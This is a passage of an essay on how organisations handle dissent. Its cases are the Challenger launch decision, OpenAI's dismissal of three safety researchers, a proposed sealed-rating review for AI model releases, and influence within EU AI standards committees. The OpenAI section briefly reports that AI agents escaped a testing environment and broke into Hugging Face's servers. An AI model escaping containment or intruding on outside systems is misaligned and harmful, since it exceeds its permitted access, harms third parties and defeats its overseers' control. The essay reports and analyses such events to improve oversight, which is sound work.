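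The engineers' case was also weaker than it now seems. They couldn't say how much the cold increased the danger, and an earlier launch at 75°F had also damaged the seals. Better analysis might have helped them. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated from the earlier flights' data that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F was about 13%. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and engineers had come to accept seal damage as normal over several years, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives.

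Objections are often wrong, and managers learn to discount them. Suppose 2% of launches have a fatal flaw, and engineers object to 80% of the flawed launches and 10% of the sound ones. A launch that draws an objection would then have a 14% chance of being flawed, so most objections would be false alarms. But 14% is seven times the 2% risk for launches overall, so a manager who has seen six false alarms in a row would still be wrong to ignore the next objection.

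### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Two of the OpenAI researchers who worked on the company's own investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the start of October, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

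The three gave their account in a four-page letter published on 8 October. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra and doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

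Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

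OpenAI said the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and keep the pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

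The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company that holds information useful to hackers needs strict rules about sharing it, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage the remaining staff from objecting, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. No one has published data on whether OpenAI's staff now object less often.

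The launch example shows why this would matter to an executive who wants good advice. When engineers speak freely, a launch that draws no objection has about a 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw. If fear halves the number of both valid and mistaken objections, that chance rises to 1.3%, so the executive has less reason to be reassured when nobody objects.

### A review with sealed ratings

The procedure below would leave the final decision to the executive but make the panel's advice harder to distort. It assumes the executive is one of the panel's seven members.

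1. The executive writes down how much risk the company will accept, and the whole panel gets the test results at least a day in advance. Having the limit on file first stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the estimates.
2. Each member privately estimates the share of attacks that will succeed, gives their reasons and lists any facts that the others may not know. They send these sealed ratings to someone who doesn't report to the executive, such as a member of the board's staff.
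3. That person circulates every reason without names, followed by the spread of estimates.
4. The panel discusses the reasons. Somebody else chairs, and the executive may ask questions but gives no opinion until everyone else has finished. The case for speaking last is mostly indirect, because experiments on deference and speaking order haven't tested it in leaders.
5. Everyone sends in a second sealed rating.
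6. The executive decides and writes a page or two explaining why. The explanation answers each objection that someone still holds and names the evidence that would change the decision. The objectors check that it states their view fairly, and a copy goes to the board.

With the panel's usual estimates, the first median is 25%, below the 30% limit. As in the Delphi example, the tester's written account of the flaw could raise the second median to 35%. The executive could still release the model to a few hundred trusted users, but would have to explain why such a limited release makes a 35% failure rate tolerable.

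The organiser should record the executive's first estimate but leave it out of the figures circulated to the panel. After a dozen reviews, the board could check whether the panel's second ratings tend to move towards that unseen estimate. A single shift proves nothing, because the executive may have been right. Regular shifts towards the executive's view, even when later tests contradict it, would suggest that panel members are guessing what the executive wants.

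No AI company appears to have tested this whole procedure. Experiments give some support to making private estimates before and after a discussion, but the case for replying to dissent in writing rests mainly on the shuttle inquiries. A company could test the procedure by using it on alternate releases and comparing how many serious problems each kind of review missed, though it would need many releases to draw a meaningful conclusion from any difference.

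### What the procedure costs

The extra work is modest. Suppose each of the seven members spends an hour on the first rating and 15 minutes on the second, the organiser spends three hours on the summary, and the executive spends four on the written decision. That is about 16 hours of staff time, not counting the meeting, which would have happened anyway. Delay is a bigger problem, because the steps might take two or three days while a launch waits. In an emergency, members could send a numerical rating and a one-sentence explanation a few minutes before a call. OpenAI's framework already has a fast track for urgent cases.

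A more serious drawback is that a written objection could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, so lawyers may advise the company to write down as little as possible. An objection can also describe a weakness in enough detail to help an attacker. The company could keep such details in a restricted appendix and record only the judgment in the main file. This would not remove the legal risk, but a file showing that the executive answered the objection is probably easier to defend than one that omits it.

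In a small team, people can often guess who wrote an unsigned comment. Adding raters from other teams would help, as would an outside specialist who has no career at the company. Dissenters could get some protection if a board committee had to read the reasons before the company dismissed anyone who had filed an objection in the past year. The company could still dismiss people for misconduct, but someone outside the management line would know why.

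Members might also file objections to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. If every member attaches a list of worries to every release, the executive will stop reading them. Asking for a probability with each objection makes self-protective objections less useful, since a member who gives a 40% chance of a serious incident at every launch will soon have a poor forecasting record.

### Outside tests

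Outsiders can check a company's judgment without worrying about promotion there. For example, an outside laboratory could check OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra for cybersecurity by letting the model attack a simulated company network with strong defences.

If the model broke into the simulated network unaided, that would be evidence that the rating wasn't exaggerated. But a model can meet the threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Success against one simulated network would be evidence mostly of the second ability. If the testers switched off the model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, they would also learn little about whether those safeguards would stop a criminal.

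Such a test would check a rating that is already high. If the worry is that a senior person has talked a panel into playing down a danger, the most informative models to test are those the company rated just below a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the company works with outside testers if it decides a model needs deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. The people whose judgment needs checking therefore have a large say in when that happens. Anthropic's policy sets out how the company selects outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews must cover, which leaves less to decide under pressure before a launch.

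Outside tests can also improve the panel. Before the results arrive, each member could privately estimate the chance that the model will break into the test network. If it succeeds, a member who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01, and one who said 40% has 0.36. Scores from one test would mostly reflect luck, but after ten or twenty tests the company could compare the executive's record with everyone else's.

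## Standards committees

Unlike a company's internal model reviewers, the members of a standards committee come from dozens of employers, and no chief executive can settle their disagreements. The dominant voice is often an organisation, which can send several people, supply the first draft and keep attending for years.

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as test an AI system, in enough detail for a company to follow and an auditor to check. Once the European Commission has approved a European AI standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is usually the easiest.

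### From first draft to national vote

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, divides its work among five working groups. A convenor chairs each group, and an editor maintains each draft. National standards bodies nominate the experts, who propose changes in written comments. The group then decides whether to accept, adapt or reject each comment.

When the working group has agreed on a draft, the national bodies open a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even people who don't belong to their national body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. In each country, a "mirror committee" settles the national position. The working group answers the comments, and the national bodies then hold a final ballot, the Formal Vote.

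| Stage | Who decides | How an organisation can gain extra influence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group, with the convenor judging whether it agrees | Supplying the first text or sending several experts |
| National position | The mirror committee in each country | Joining the committees of several countries |
| Answering comments | The working group, often starting from the editor's proposed answers | Paying someone to work through all the comments |
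| Formal Vote | National standards bodies | Employing people who head delegations, though they must follow the national position |

### What one objector or one editor can do

Committees work by consensus. The entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, takes its definition from a guide by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It defines consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Members must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't have to be unanimous.

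Suppose a working group wants developers to test their safeguards against attackers who split a request across several messages. The draft says developers "shall" run the test, which makes it a requirement. One member, who works for a large developer, wants "should", which would make it a recommendation.

The convenor has to judge whether the objection concerns a substantial issue, whether one developer is an important part of the concerned interests, and whether the member still objects after the group has tried to find a compromise. The convenor can record the objection and move on if the member speaks only for a small firm, but this is much harder if several large developers or a whole country share the objection. The weight of an objection therefore depends partly on who makes it, which the Delphi method tries to prevent.

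An objector who can't block a clause can still delay it. If the group discusses this clause at ten meetings, a volunteer who attends 80% of meetings has only an 11% chance of being at all ten, while the developer's employee attends as part of the job. The others may eventually accept "should" just to finish the draft. As in DeGroot's model, the person who refuses to change position gains influence. The rule can also protect people with little power, since the working group must try to resolve a substantial objection even if it comes from a consumer group that has no vote.

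An energetic editor can have more influence than any objector. If a draft attracts 400 comments and the group has 20 hours to discuss them at ten minutes each, it will get through 120. The editor's proposed answers to the other 280 will probably stand. This matters even if the editor is honest, because writers usually find their own sentences clearer than their critics do.

The text a committee starts from matters too, as JTC 21's work on quality management showed. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, describes pressure from large US technology companies to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with how organisations run themselves, while the AI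 Act regulates products. The group eventually agreed to go through the ISO/IEC text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

The companies did not get what they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies deliberately delayed the work to keep it at the international level. Sincere disagreement takes just as long, so this is hard to prove.

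### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

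The campaign group added the first two rows and reported that corporate interests held 55% of the places it could identify. It found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, while most European companies had one.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the membership as more than 200. With exactly 200 members, the corporate and consultancy share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing people were in that group, to 68%, if all of them were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants may be especially keen to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

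A later count appears to contradict the campaign group's, but the difference may come from how consultants were classified. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 sent to its experts in March 2025. Civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's count had described themselves as independent, everyone other than company employees would make up 62% of that count. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered the questionnaire or who counted as independent.

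Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can also join several mirror committees. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager.

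The effective number of speakers, which measures how concentrated talk is, can be adapted to employers. If seven of the twenty people in a room work for one company and the other thirteen each have a different employer, the effective number of employers is about 6.5. A convenor who counts twenty people, or even seven national delegations, will overestimate how many independent opinions there are.

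National bodies hold the votes, and civil society is even weaker there. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the 89 members of the British AI committee, and 30 industry members among the 52 on the Dutch one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but an experienced head of delegation can help shape it beforehand.

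### The case for company experts

The Commission has defended industry's role on the grounds that standards are highly technical and companies are their main users. Its own advisory groups require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, but it argued that the same rule in JTC 21 would shut out the companies that build AI systems and remove much of the needed knowledge.

The argument for including developers' staff on standards committees is a good one on questions of fact. The person who runs a developer's safeguard tests knows how long they take, which attacks they miss and what the logs record. A standard written without that person might require a test that nobody can carry out.

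Experience in building AI systems counts for less when the question is how much risk other people should bear. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to be "acceptable", and that experience doesn't show what level is acceptable. *Standardised bias?* reports that some commentators see a dilemma here. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but stakeholders with opposing interests may never agree on them.

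A dispute over the word "risk" shows how a technical definition can settle a question of values. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The companies' technical knowledge had not prevented this problem, but an outside check corrected it when the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirement.

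The standards bodies consider their process unusually open. CEN-CENELEC wrote in October 2025 that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, and pointed to a task group on inclusiveness, workshops and newsletters. An organisation representing small businesses convenes the working group on risk and quality management, and a trade union representative chairs the inclusiveness task group. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers.

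People outside the committee cannot easily test either side's account because the working documents are confidential. A researcher with access could compare how often the working groups accepted comments from companies, universities and civil society. Acceptance rates would be an imperfect measure of influence, since companies may send more useful comments, but they would be a better measure than a count of members.

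### JTC 21's work up to late 2026

Besides the small drafting group, the measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 allow them to publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go towards the next version. A consumer group could therefore correctly point out a flaw, and the text could still take legal effect before the flaw is fixed.

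According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus. The November 2025 ETUC newsletter reports that the chair prepared an implementation plan to take such concerns into account. JTC 21 also set strict time limits for resolving comments. This reduces the advantage of people who can keep arguing for months, but it gives the editor more influence, because the group will examine fewer of the proposed answers to comments.

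The working group agreed unanimously on the draft quality-management standard in October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. It was the first standard written to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, the European consumer body, contributed from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026.

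The boards had hoped to finish all the standards by the end of 2026. The draft on risk management, probably the most important for safety, was still open for comment in Germany until 11 November (DIN, the national body, 2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The EU also moved the deadline when it amended the AI Act in 2026, and the act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

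The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted JTC 21's minutes and its experts' affiliations made public. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important issues remained, including public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. The inquiry closed on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

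In October the Commission proposed changes to the rules for all European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four and make it easier for smaller firms to participate. Shorter projects would help people who can't afford to attend for six years, as long as the comment stages aren't shortened.

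### Rules against dominance

Some standards organisations prohibit dominance outright. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US organisations that write standards and requires them to follow its due process rules, under which no interest category, individual or organisation may dominate. Emilspec's *Due Process* defines dominance as using "superior leverage, strength, or representation" to lead or sway the process so that other views do not get a fair hearing.

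ANSI's definition of dominance is narrower than influence out of proportion to knowledge. If a company sends five experts to every meeting, answers each comment politely and wears everyone else down over three years, a complaint under that definition might well fail, because the company has not excluded anyone's viewpoint. The engineering association IEEE uses a slightly broader definition in IEEE SA's *Dominance FAQs*, which also counts using superior leverage, strength or representation to hinder a project's progress. That could cover a persistent objector backed by a large organisation.

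ANSI has a separate rule on balance, which is easier to measure. Historically, the test has been that no interest category should make up more than a third of the group voting on a safety-related standard (ANSI, 2005). JTC 21 isn't subject to this rule, but it would fail by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, with companies at 38% even excluding consultants. The result depends on the categories, though. If the committee separated companies that build AI from those that buy it, each group might fall below a third.

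The test is also less strict than it sounds. ANSI (2007) explained that balance is a goal, that the requirement is to seek it through outreach, and that the historical criteria are not hard-and-fast. This is understandable, since an organisation can't force consumer groups to volunteer. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance and sometimes dramatic differences in how organisations apply it.

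Balance rules also cover how many seats each group has but not how much time its members spend on the work, so a committee could have equal numbers of company and civil society members while the company members do nearly all the drafting.

### Rough consensus on the internet

Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, look for "rough consensus" and try to avoid counting people. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains that a group has to address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate them all. A chair who has made sure that every objection was addressed can declare rough consensus while somebody still objects.

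In the split-request example, if ninety people support the clause and one points out that the test can't work on encrypted messages, the group has no rough consensus until it answers that point. If the one objector says only that the test is expensive, and the group has already considered the cost and accepted it, the chair can go ahead. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against may, if the hundred raise nothing that the group hasn't already answered. Under this approach, a company would lose most of the benefit of sending seven people to say the same thing.

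Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer. This shows roughly where the group stands without producing a tally, and Resnick thinks it should start a conversation, not end one. Asking whether anybody can't live with an option draws out serious problems better than asking whether everyone likes it, which invites complaints about taste.

The method relies heavily on the chair, who decides whether an objection has been properly answered. Chairs have employers too, and a chair who favours one side can call an argument "addressed" too soon. Participants can appeal, but that again takes time and persistence. Resnick, who worked for the chip company Qualcomm, also admitted that many IETF practices did not match these principles.

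Rough consensus probably works best when engineers can test an objection, such as a claim that a protocol loses data. They can't test whether a 2% error rate in a hiring system is acceptable, so a chair who declared that an objection to that rate had been answered would be choosing between values.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, instead of waiting for a standard. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

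Letting each of 1,000 people speak for three minutes would take 50 hours, so most could contribute only in writing. Developers had a considerable advantage because they could talk to the chairs and vice-chairs directly, in dedicated workshops that other participants could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that in April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

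One reply is that the AI Act set the process up this way. It lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draft codes, and gives civil society, academics and other experts a supporting role. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, also argued that the code would make developers, most of them non-European, follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they are uniquely placed to address. Separate workshops are a reasonable way to learn about confidential tests, and developers may say more when their critics aren't in the room.

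Some developers and their allies thought the code was too demanding. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to push back against it. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025. So the companies did not get everything they wanted, but the workshops may still have made the code weaker than it would otherwise have been.

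The chairs could have made this easier to judge by publishing their own text before each workshop, then listing what they changed afterwards and why. Outsiders could then have judged it without knowing which company had asked for each change.

### Which small-group methods carry over

Standards committees already use written comments, which give quiet members a hearing. The comments would protect independent judgment better if members submitted them before seeing anyone else's. In JTC 21, this should happen in the mirror committee, because most delegates have a national position to defend by the time they meet at European level.

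Simultaneous straw polls are also useful early on. Before a working group discusses a clause, a convenor could ask everyone to answer "Can you live with this clause?" at the same time, so that nobody can wait to see how the large companies respond. This would help less in a vote between delegations, whose members come with instructions and have little freedom to copy one another.

Rotating editors would prevent one person from controlling a text for years, but each new editor would have to learn why the group chose its wording, and experienced company staff might guide the newcomer. Two editors with different interests may be a better choice. The AI Act's advisory forum did something similar in November 2026, when its members elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No experiment seems to have compared paired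 editors with single ones.

Organisations dominate committees mainly through the staff time they can pay for, and funding other groups addresses this. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year in total to the four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. This covers all European standards, not just those on AI. The money pays people to attend and read drafts, but it doesn't give them a vote.

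Anonymity mostly doesn't work in standards committees. Delegates speak for a country, and to find a compromise, the others need to know which country will vote against a clause. People at home also need to know what their delegate agreed to. An editor could remove names and countries from purely technical comments before proposing answers, although colleagues would recognise some of the authors. Medians don't help either, because the committee has to agree on wording, which has no median.

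According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants in JTC 21 meetings currently hear a speaker's name and country but not their employer, and consultants don't have to declare their clients. This can make one company's opinion look like the opinion of several countries. Delphi panels hide names so that a person's rank doesn't add weight to their argument, but JTC 21 hides the information participants need to notice a company's influence.

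The Commission argued that publishing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. But members could declare their employers and clients to one another without publishing anything. Before declaring consensus on an important clause, the convenor could then check whether the clause would still have enough support if any one company's staff and consultants were left out. If not, the convenor should ask that company for its evidence and let the other members question it.
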